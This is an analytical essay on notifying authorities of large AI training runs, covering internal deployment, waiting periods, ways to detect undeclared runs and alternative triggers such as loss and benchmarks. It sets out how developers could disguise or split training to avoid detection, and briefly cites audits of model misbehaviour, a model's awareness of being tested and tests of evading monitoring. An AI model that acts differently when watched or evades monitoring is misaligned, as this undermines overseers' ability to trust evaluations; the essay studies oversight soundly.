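Companies have a strong reason to keep a good model to themselves for a while. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and that it let the team bring some plans forward by six months (reproduced in Liberty, *Living One Model Ahead*, 2026). His post is partly advertising for Astra, but researchers also expect companies to hold models back. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who answered clearly expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release.

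Some models may never be released, and developers would then never have to file a report that is due at release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports on employees who believe their companies' newest models are too powerful ever to release.

California's summaries of internal use are not a reliable substitute. If a large developer files a summary every three months and uses a new model internally for six weeks, there is only a 46% chance that a filing date falls within those weeks. Delaney and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close this gap.

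Such a rule needs a clear definition of internal deployment. Kwon and Casper define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and warn that companies can blur the line between exempt research and regulated deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead focuses on what the model does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. The model's use is the better trigger for a notice, because a developer could escape the first definition by giving a few outsiders access. The trigger should also cover unfinished versions, because otherwise a company could use a model for months and say that training wasn't complete.

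The European notice avoids these problems if the provider intends to sell the model, because it is due around the start of training. But a developer could postpone its decision about a European release until it has used the model internally for six months, and argue that it was not a provider until then. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) weakens that argument by treating a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exemption for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so on this reading a company that builds a model above 10^25 FLOP into its engineers' coding tools can't rely on it. No court has confirmed this reading, so a law that required notice of every run above the threshold, whatever the developer's release plans, would be clearer.

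### Waiting periods and urgent work

A required wait after training could also give an authority time to test a model, however quickly the company had trained it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Under the proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version.

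Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the proposal would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because companies would continue research with their previous model. The wait therefore might not slow progress much, but 60 days could still be enough for an authority to complete its tests. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go further and require at least 90 days of public release before a company could use a model to build its successor. That would reveal the model to everyone, including people who might misuse it. A confidential notice would be safer if the authority only needs to know that the model exists.

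Developers would probably ask for an exception to any waiting period for urgent work, such as retraining a model during a cyberattack. Russia's routine use of the Vienna Document's exception for snap exercises shows how easily such an exception can defeat the rule. A rule that requires only notice, with no waiting period, has little need for an exception, because sending an estimate takes minutes and doesn't delay the work, and an emergency repair is unlikely to need anything close to 10^25 FLOP. If legislators did allow one, they could still require a one-line notice before the run started and let the developer send the details up to 72 hours later. They could also limit how many times a year a company may use the exception.

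## How could an unreported run be found?

A developer can hide the size of a training run by declaring too low a figure or by not declaring the run at all. When the figure is too low, the authority already knows which company and model to examine and has to check one number. It first has to discover that an undeclared run exists, usually from evidence held by cloud companies, chip sellers, electricity suppliers or the developer's own employees.

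### Checking a declared figure

An authority can compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates that Erben and colleagues want developers to report. They also suggest a third estimate, based on chip-hours inferred from electricity use. To understate its total computation, a developer would then have to falsify the inputs to all three estimates so that the results still agreed. The Commission can already ask for most of these inputs, because the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their computation, training time and known or estimated energy consumption.

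The electricity estimate is rough. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 server uses about 1 kilowatt per chip, plus another 30% to 110% for cooling. If cooling adds 60%, the hypothetical developer's 10,000 chips use about 13.4 gigawatt-hours in 35 days. An official who has the electricity bill and knows the chips ran at 40% utilisation, but doesn't know how much power went to cooling, can conclude only that the run took between 9.1 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the European threshold, so the official can't tell from the bill whether the developer had to notify, but could tell that a claim of 4 × 10^24 FLOP was too low.

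Erben and colleagues would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This threshold is too lenient, since a developer could understate one estimate eightfold without exceeding it. Honest estimates by the two standard methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so an authority could reasonably ask the developer to explain any larger gap.

Erben and colleagues concede that even a strict comparison can miss a careful fraud if the developer supplies every figure. The authority therefore needs at least one figure from someone else.

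### What cloud companies can confirm

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has such a figure. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and examined the privacy policies of several. They found that cloud companies already record which hardware a customer uses and for how long, for billing, and that customers can hardly alter these records. Cloud companies also measure power consumption and network traffic to maintain their equipment.

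These records give an upper limit on the size of a customer's run, so they are most useful for ruling customers out. A company that rented 1,000 H100s for 40 days can't have used more than about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the chips ran nonstop at their peak 8-bit speed. If a customer's upper limit is above 10^25 FLOP, the authority still has to find out how much of the rented time went into training.

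Many large developers own their data centres or have close ties to their cloud company, so the records may not be independent. Jurisdiction is also an obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. This would help honest developers settle a dispute, but a developer with an undeclared run would not take part.

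Other researchers are working on checks that don't require trust in the developer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs correspond to that traffic. The method could reveal undeclared work in a monitored cluster, but it couldn't reveal a cluster the authority doesn't know about.

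### Tracing customers, chips and buildings

To find an undeclared run, an authority can start with the customers who rent enough chips to perform one. Executive Order 14110, for example, required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models and report them to the Commerce Department. But Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of the information they give when they open an account, and suggest copying the more thorough checks that banks make on high-risk customers, including finding out who ultimately owns a company. These checks are practical because few customers rent that many chips.

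A new American export rule already depends on who owns a data centre's customers. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these include any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. To comply, a data centre has to find out who controls its customers. A notification system could use the same information, though the rule itself doesn't require anyone to report a training run.

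An authority could also keep a register of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. About 3.4 million chips outside China belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners, and the hypothetical run needs 0.3% of that number.

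Satellite images can help find large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be reliably detected only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because analysts recognise them mainly by their cooling equipment. The hypothetical developer's site uses about 16 megawatts with cooling, so it would probably be visible. But an image can't show whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

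Financial records can lead investigators to the same site. One recent cost model assumes a price of $25,000 per H100. At that price, 10,000 chips cost $250 million before servers and buildings, a sum that is hard to hide from auditors and lenders. Renting the chips for 35 days costs a tenth of that or less and would look like an ordinary cloud bill, so purchase records are most useful against developers that own their hardware.

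### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for finding a run that a developer has split between jobs, accounts or cloud companies. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Cloud companies can measure the main features of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
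3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central authority.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a slower run would fall behind the state of the art.

The measurements include the number and type of chips, the job's duration, traffic between machines and with the outside world, and energy use. Some cloud companies also record how heavily each chip and its memory are used.

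The method first sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". If the customer declares a job as training, the cloud company accepts that. Otherwise, it checks the job's total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines against a set limit for each. It classifies the job as training if all three limits are reached, and as potentially training if only one or two are.

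The method then adds up the operations in each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines consecutive jobs and simultaneous jobs that exchange large amounts of data. If the total number of operations or their rate reaches a limit, the authority inspects the customer.

The limit for individual jobs has to be much lower than the legal threshold, or the calculation would leave out the parts of a split run. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24. The same ratio would give 10^23 in Europe, and 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reach that in seven hours. Many companies that only run finished models would therefore appear on the list. Seferis and Fist accept this because they prefer an unnecessary inspection to a missed run.

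A strong argument that an unreported run could be found is that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. A disguised run would therefore still exceed the limit on total operations. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the job would look suspicious. An inspector would still have to distinguish it from all the lawful jobs of the same size.

Seferis and Fist support the method with analysis but did not test it on real or simulated jobs, so nobody knows how many runs it would miss or how many innocent customers it would flag.

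### Who shares the data, and who is the customer?

At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a reporting system would need reports from many smaller cloud companies as well as the largest ones. About 530 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform that much computation in 18 months, and far more than ten companies can rent out that many chips. The assumption that fewer than ten cloud companies matter may hold for frontier runs.

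Data sharing is a bigger problem, because the hypothetical developer can stay below the threshold at each cloud company by using just two. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing between companies is limited and consider the obstacle mainly political. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) are more pessimistic in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They expect detection to be difficult without this sharing and write that work on customer identification and monitoring isn't keeping up with training methods. The evidence suggests they are right about the present, since neither the AI Act nor the American state laws require cloud companies to report customers' training jobs to a common authority.

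Even with shared data, the calculation starts from a single customer identifier, so two affiliates with separate identifiers would have separate totals, both below the threshold. Cloud companies could solve this by reporting each customer's ultimate parent, which they may now have to establish for the American export rule. Unrelated companies that train the same model in turn have no common parent, so only a legal rule that counts computing by model can connect their work.

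Seferis and Fist also admit that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a frontier model with very little data passing between the parts. They considered this unproven because the experiments they cited used models of up to a billion parameters. More recent experiments have used much larger models.

### Recognising training from outside

Workload classification, or judging from outside measurements what kind of job a chip is running, would reduce the number of unnecessary inspections. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested it with readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded nine kinds of reading every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The runs covered training, the use of finished models and unrelated work such as scientific simulation.

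They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to recognise training. Over five rounds, they tried to evade it with disguised training and retrained it on the disguises that had worked. To measure how well it detected new kinds of disguise, they left one family of disguises at a time out of its training data and tested it on that family.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
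| All jobs together | 98.2% classified correctly |
| Disguises the classifier had not seen, on average | 95.2% detected |
| Disguised training across several chips | At least 99.6% detected |
| New disguises by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43% to 87% detected |

These results are impressive, but the largest tests used eight chips, and a cluster of 10,000 may behave differently. The classifier also mistook about 3% of other jobs for training. If a cloud company has 1,000 large jobs and ten of them are training, the classifier would find nearly all ten but also flag about 30 others, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Most training is also lawful and far below the threshold, so the authority would still need to know the size of each run.

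Seferis and Fist flag jobs mainly by size. Without a good classifier, their method would still produce a list of suspect jobs, but the list might be too long to use. Rahman and Tajdari therefore go too far when they argue that the method fails if customers can disguise their jobs from the cloud company.

The readings can't be trusted if the developer can falsify them. A developer that rents chips usually can't do this, but one that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring a developer that owns its chips would require protected hardware and authenticated readings.

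An external electricity meter avoids this problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for the regular rhythm of training in a whole facility's power use. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to get the same result. If the hypothetical developer needed the same extra computation, its run would cost between $25 million and $92 million instead of $13 million to $25 million. The developer could avoid that extra cost by filing a short notice, but the method still has to be shown to work on a real data centre.

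It is easier to detect that training is happening than to measure how much computation it uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper bound on a dishonest operator's computation, but describes how tight a bound outside measurements such as power draw can give as an open question. A power meter could therefore prompt an inspection without establishing that a run exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

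### Runs spread over many small sites

Distributed training uses chips at several distant sites to train one model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds from a simulation that developers could train large models across many small sites, at extra cost. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold, so the simulation extrapolates well beyond published experiments. The paper also gives judgements of how well several countermeasures would work.

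| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration above a memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

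Rahman recommends the first four. A chip register is especially useful because distributed training is less efficient and needs more chips in total. Location checks would use a signal from each chip to verify roughly where it is, but most existing chips don't support this.

The memory limit is an amendment to a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The original proposal would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The amendment would add any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site has to hold the model, or part of it, in memory during training, so to stay under the limit an evader would have to use smaller models or divide them between sites, which is less efficient.

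Rahman estimates that the amendment would raise the cost of evasion at 10^25 FLOP by about 50% and require roughly five times as many sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the research, says the cost would nearly double. Rahman's later estimate is more cautious, but both expect the extra sites to make discovery more likely.

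Parshall studied whether electricity data could reveal sites this small. With cooling, 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American households. Most businesses use much less electricity at night, so a steady load of this size stands out. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. In British Columbia, BC Hydro looked for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity by comparing the power entering its lines with the power its meters recorded. It cut annual theft by more than 80%.

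The method works less well when a small site shares a meter with a much larger electricity user. Inspectors would then have to visit the large users that might host such a site. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out.

### Where the researchers disagree

| Source | Evidence | Conclusion | Main condition |
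|---|---|---|---|
| Seferis and Fist | Analysis without an experiment | Cloud companies can probably detect split runs | They share data and know their customers |
| Kryś and colleagues | Review of training methods | Detection is difficult | Cloud companies don't share data |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Tests on up to eight chips at once | Chip readings usually reveal training | Nobody can falsify the readings |
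| Rahman | Simulation based on published experiments | Existing technical checks are insufficient for small sites | Training methods work at larger scale |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Review of eight treaty proposals | Finding hidden chips becomes infeasible as sites shrink | Chips are already outside official control |
| Parshall | Electricity data and calculations | Utilities can find most small sites with their own meters | Authorities can use grid data |

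Some of these conclusions are compatible because they concern different developers. Seferis and Fist consider customers who rent chips from a few cloud companies, whereas Rahman considers a developer that owns chips at many sites. A cloud reporting system could detect the customers' runs and still receive no data about the developer that owns its chips.

Sources disagree about whether electricity use would reveal small sites. Rahman writes that sites below the monitoring threshold would be undetectable by electrical means, and Koopmanschap and Barten also expect detection to fail as sites become smaller. Parshall has the better evidence, because utilities have found loads of the same size. But those utilities had direct access to their own networks, and a government would need that access nationwide, along with thousands of inspectors. That effort might suit a treaty that prohibits large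 training runs, but it would be out of proportion for a law that only requires developers to send a short notice.

### People who know about the run

An employee can reveal a run that no instrument has detected. Engineers know which model they are training, and finance staff know what the chips cost. Erben and colleagues recommend giving employees of both developers and cloud companies secure channels for anonymous reports and protection from retaliation. The AI Act already applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act.

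Laws could reward whistleblowers as well as protect them. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. That share of a €15 million European fine would be €1.5 million to €4.5 million, but for California's maximum fine of $1 million it would be at most $300,000, which is less persuasive for someone risking a career in a small industry. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would create a similar programme for illegal chip exports, and legislators could do the same for undeclared training.

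Distributed runs are more exposed to whistleblowers because they need more people to install and maintain equipment. However, a technician who looks after one site may not know what is happening at the others or that the total exceeds a threshold. A few engineers who understand the whole project are likely to be better witnesses than hundreds of contractors. An authority could help both groups by publishing a plain description of what developers must report.

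### What random inspections can find

Suppose an authority knows of 200 possible sites, ten of which take part in an undeclared run. If it inspects 20 at random, the probability that it visits at least one of the ten is:

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 66%

The fraction 180/200 is the chance that one participating site escapes inspection, and the later fractions give the chance for each of the others in turn. If the whole run is at a single site, the chance of a visit is only 10%. Random inspections are therefore more likely to reach some part of a run when it is spread over more sites.

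Inspectors can visit a site taking part in an unreported run without finding proof of a violation. They may find chips running a job whose purpose they can't establish, or a small part of a model with no record of the other sites. If they recognise a participating site only half the time, the chance of detecting the multi-site run falls from 66% to about 41%. For a run at one site, the chance falls to 5%.

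If electricity and purchase records reduce the list to 50 sites and all ten participating sites are still on it, 20 inspections have a 99.7% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. Inspectors also need the right to follow evidence to other sites before the developer can remove equipment or delete records. European states limited military inspections to a small annual quota, but an AI law could allow an extra visit whenever an inspection produced evidence of another site.

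### When silence pays

A developer that cares only about money has a reason to notify if:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authority detects and proves the violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the developer gains by staying silent. G could include the avoided cost of extra safety tests and security, or the value of keeping a project secret.

With a fine of €15 million and a 41% chance of detection, the expected penalty is about €6.2 million, so a developer that would save €3 million by staying silent does better by notifying. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only €750,000, and the same developer would stay silent. A fine of $1 million can't deter a developer that expects to gain more than that, even if detection is certain.

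Alphabet's maximum European fine is about €9 billion, so even a 1% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of €90 million. But authorities rarely impose the maximum, and managers may underestimate the chance of getting caught. On the other hand, a company could lose much more than the fine if the Commission withdrew its model from the market or customers lost trust in it. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of detection, so the calculation is best used to check whether a penalty is obviously too small.

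### Privacy and trade secrets

An authority should ask for the least revealing evidence that can answer its question. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates partly because chip-hours reveal less about a developer's work than model design and dataset size do. For a declared run, total chip-hours and electricity use would usually be enough for a first check. The authority could request detailed logs only if the figures did not match.

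Cloud reports are more sensitive because they could reveal a competitor's plans. Some cloud companies also develop AI models, so they should send customer data to a public authority rather than to one another. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers, but this would do little to protect a company whose 10,000-chip cluster is well known in the industry. Access controls and a deadline for deleting old records would protect customers better.

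Chip readings show when a company is working and how heavily it uses its equipment, even though they don't contain code or training data. Heim and colleagues warn that detailed measurements of individual machines could also reveal information about a customer's data. Collecting these readings continuously from every customer would be hard to justify when billing records can rule out an unreported run for most of them.

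Electricity monitoring raises wider privacy concerns because meters also record what happens in homes. Parshall's calculations suggest that even a 16-chip site would use far more electricity than a normal household, so an authority could leave homes out. In the United States, commercial customers have weaker constitutional protection against searches than households, and officials can sometimes get an administrative warrant. Erben and colleagues would reserve satellite images and other intelligence methods for high-risk companies that the authority suspects of persistent fraud.

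## Is training compute still the right trigger?

A developer can count every operation honestly, stay below a compute threshold and still build one of the world's most capable models. Anthropic's figures suggest that this already happens under California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less compute than that to train (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Some of the models below the threshold had advanced the frontier.

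backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes reinforcement learning. One participant in the thread points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above the threshold. Even so, California requires no release report for a model below it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still cover a model that took, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

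### How fast the requirement falls

Developers keep finding training methods that produce the same ability with less computation. The best recent figures measure a related quantity, the price of using a model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

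Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, so this isn't a rate for training compute. The rate also slows with time. The price of a new ability falls about 75-fold a year at first, but less than fivefold a year two years later. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens for each task. The results probably differ because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches an old score, while Zhu follows what buyers pay across the market.

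There is little public evidence on training compute itself. A participant in the LessWrong thread guesses that the improvements of 2026 reduce the compute needed to train an equivalent model by a factor of about three. If that happened every year, the hypothetical developer could train the equivalent of its 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP a year later, and would not have to notify.

A training run below the compute threshold may produce a model that matches last year's frontier. Whether the rule needs to catch that run depends on the rule's purpose. The AI Act aims at the most advanced models, and this one may no longer be among them, though it could still be dangerous. But according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. By the time a small developer can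 cheaply train a model with an older capability, anyone may be able to download one that has it, in which case notice of another training run gives little protection.

### Ability added when the model is used

A model can also do more if it uses more computation on each request. Suppose it solves a hard programming problem in 5% of independent attempts, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

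1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The developer's training count stays the same. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early that this kind of progress challenges laws that assume developers get better models mainly through larger pre-training runs.

*Beyond Training* finds that no threshold regime attaches a duty to inference, based on a survey of three instruments: the AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code of practice. The survey leaves out California and New York, but their thresholds also count only training. The AI Act does count inference that produces private training data, so the gap concerns the use of a finished model.

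The same survey lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None of the 20, however, is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than a report on a training run does. A smaller step would be for developers to state in their notice the most computation they plan to offer per request. The authority could then test the model at that level, and the developer would have to update the notice before raising the limit.

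Even the operations that do count don't all add equally to a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, training a model to reason probably adds more ability per operation. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ widely in ability.

### Hooker's criticism and the first filter

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were short-sighted because they did not account for improvements made when a model is in use. She also argued that the relationship between training compute and risk was unstable, and that more compute did not always mean more risk. She said thresholds might soon become obsolete.

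Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism misunderstood the purpose of a threshold. They argued that compute should be a first filter, used to identify which models the authority should look at, and that tests of a model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. They conceded that such tests track risk better than compute does.

Hooker has turned out to be right about the relationship. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened. One of Heim and Koessler's recommendations has also held up poorly. They wanted to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning used so little. Yet they cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20.

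The main argument for using training compute as the trigger still holds for prior notification, because no other measure of the model is available as early. But misses are harder to correct than false alarms, because later tests can clear a harmless model that was flagged but may never be run on a model that wasn't. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses some frontier models, so it needs to be lowered or combined with a second trigger.

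### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity record and argued that developers should use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He also proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

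To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text it has not seen before. For each word fragment, the developer records the probability p that the model assigned to the fragment that came next. For N fragments:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. Under the proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, laboratories would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had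 reached a set milestone.

Loss has an advantage over a count of operations as a trigger for notices, because it falls when a developer finds better algorithms or data. Developers can also forecast loss, and can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. It does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures, which 机器之心 and Faisal both report, make this clear:

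| Model | Pre-training loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that required notice at a loss below 0.89 would catch GPT-4.5 and miss o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Kaplan's next objection is that loss is easy to game. A developer could change the last phase of pre-training, or train towards a somewhat different objective, to make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Developers training on test answers is less of a worry here than usual, because it would lower the loss and trigger the notice sooner.

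Kaplan also expects that a cap on pre-training would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, those with stronger pre-training showed less misaligned behaviour. Scores for this behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

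Each company also measures loss on its own code, so Anthropic's 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra cannot be compared. To compare models, an authority would need its own secret test text and access to every base model. The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's essay proposes no outside checks. Neither does the 30 November essay in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with independent evaluators working inside the laboratories. On the present evidence, loss is a poor trigger for notification, though it would be useful to include in a notice.

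### How other triggers could be gamed

| Trigger | When the developer knows it | How a developer could stay below it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | After the first tests | Test an unfinished version, or allow little computation per question |
| Number of users | After release | Keep the model internal, or supply it through other companies |
| Spending | Roughly, before the run | Obtain chips at a discount from an investor, or charge costs to another project |
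| Cluster size | Before the run | Use a smaller cluster for longer, or several sites |
| Developer's total compute | From its annual budget | Move experiments to contractors, or record research as customer service |

Benchmark scores come closest to what regulators care about, but a fixed score is an unreliable threshold. Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in prices changed by 0.49 log points a year because the gaps between the models' scores had shifted. A trigger that applies to the ten highest-ranked models would therefore be more robust than one set at a particular score. It would also require results for unreleased models, because otherwise a company could keep its best model out of the ranking.

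User numbers measure how far harm could spread after release. They say nothing useful about a model that 500 engineers use inside one company.

Spending is easy for accountants to record, and some American state bills have used it as a trigger. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. The hypothetical run costs $13 million to $25 million, which is above the $5 million threshold, but the bill would cover the developer only if it also spent at least $100 million in a year. Falling prices weaken such a rule because when the price of computation halves, a developer can buy twice as much for the same money.

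Cluster size is known early and is harder to disguise than the purpose of a job. But a trigger based on it would also cover companies that only run finished models, and a developer with a small cluster can reach any compute total by training for long enough.

The developer's total compute is a more promising trigger. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company that uses large experiments to find an efficient training method can shrink the final run much more easily than its whole research programme. The authority would still have to separate research compute from compute used to serve customers, and to count compute used by affiliates and contractors.

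### A worked case with three triggers

Consider a rule that requires notice when any one of these conditions applies:

1. The planned training compute is above 10^25 FLOP.
2. The planned training compute is above 10^24 FLOP, and the developer's corporate group used more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP for research and development in the past year.
3. The model took more than 10^24 FLOP and scores within ten points of the best public model on an agreed index, in any test before or after release.

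A developer uses efficient methods to train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the 9 × 10^25 FLOP its group uses for research. The model scores 170 on the benchmark, and the best public model scores 176. Under a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone, the developer would not have to notify the authority. Under the combined rule, it must notify before the run because of its group's total, and the model's score would also require a notice after the first tests. If the developer had hidden half its research with contractors, its apparent total would be 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the benchmark condition would then apply, so the authority would learn of the model after training.

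The combined rule also produces more reports. Suppose developers carry out 100 runs a year above 10^24 FLOP, 30 of them above 10^25. Of the other 70, 12 meet the condition on the group's total, 8 meet the condition on scores and 5 meet both. The number of extra notices is:

12 + 8 − 5 = 15

In an invented example, the authority receives 45 notices a year instead of 30. Eight of the extra notices concern models near the frontier that it would otherwise have missed, and it learns of five of those before training. The other seven are false alarms. The authority has to weigh learning of those eight models against handling a little more than one additional notice a month. The burden would be much greater if every notice triggered the full set of safety duties, so those duties should depend on a closer look at the model.

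The word "any" is essential because it means a developer has to stay below every limit to escape this rule. Under the Michigan bill, a developer could escape by staying below either of its two limits. California's duties for large developers have the same weakness, because they apply only to developers that exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

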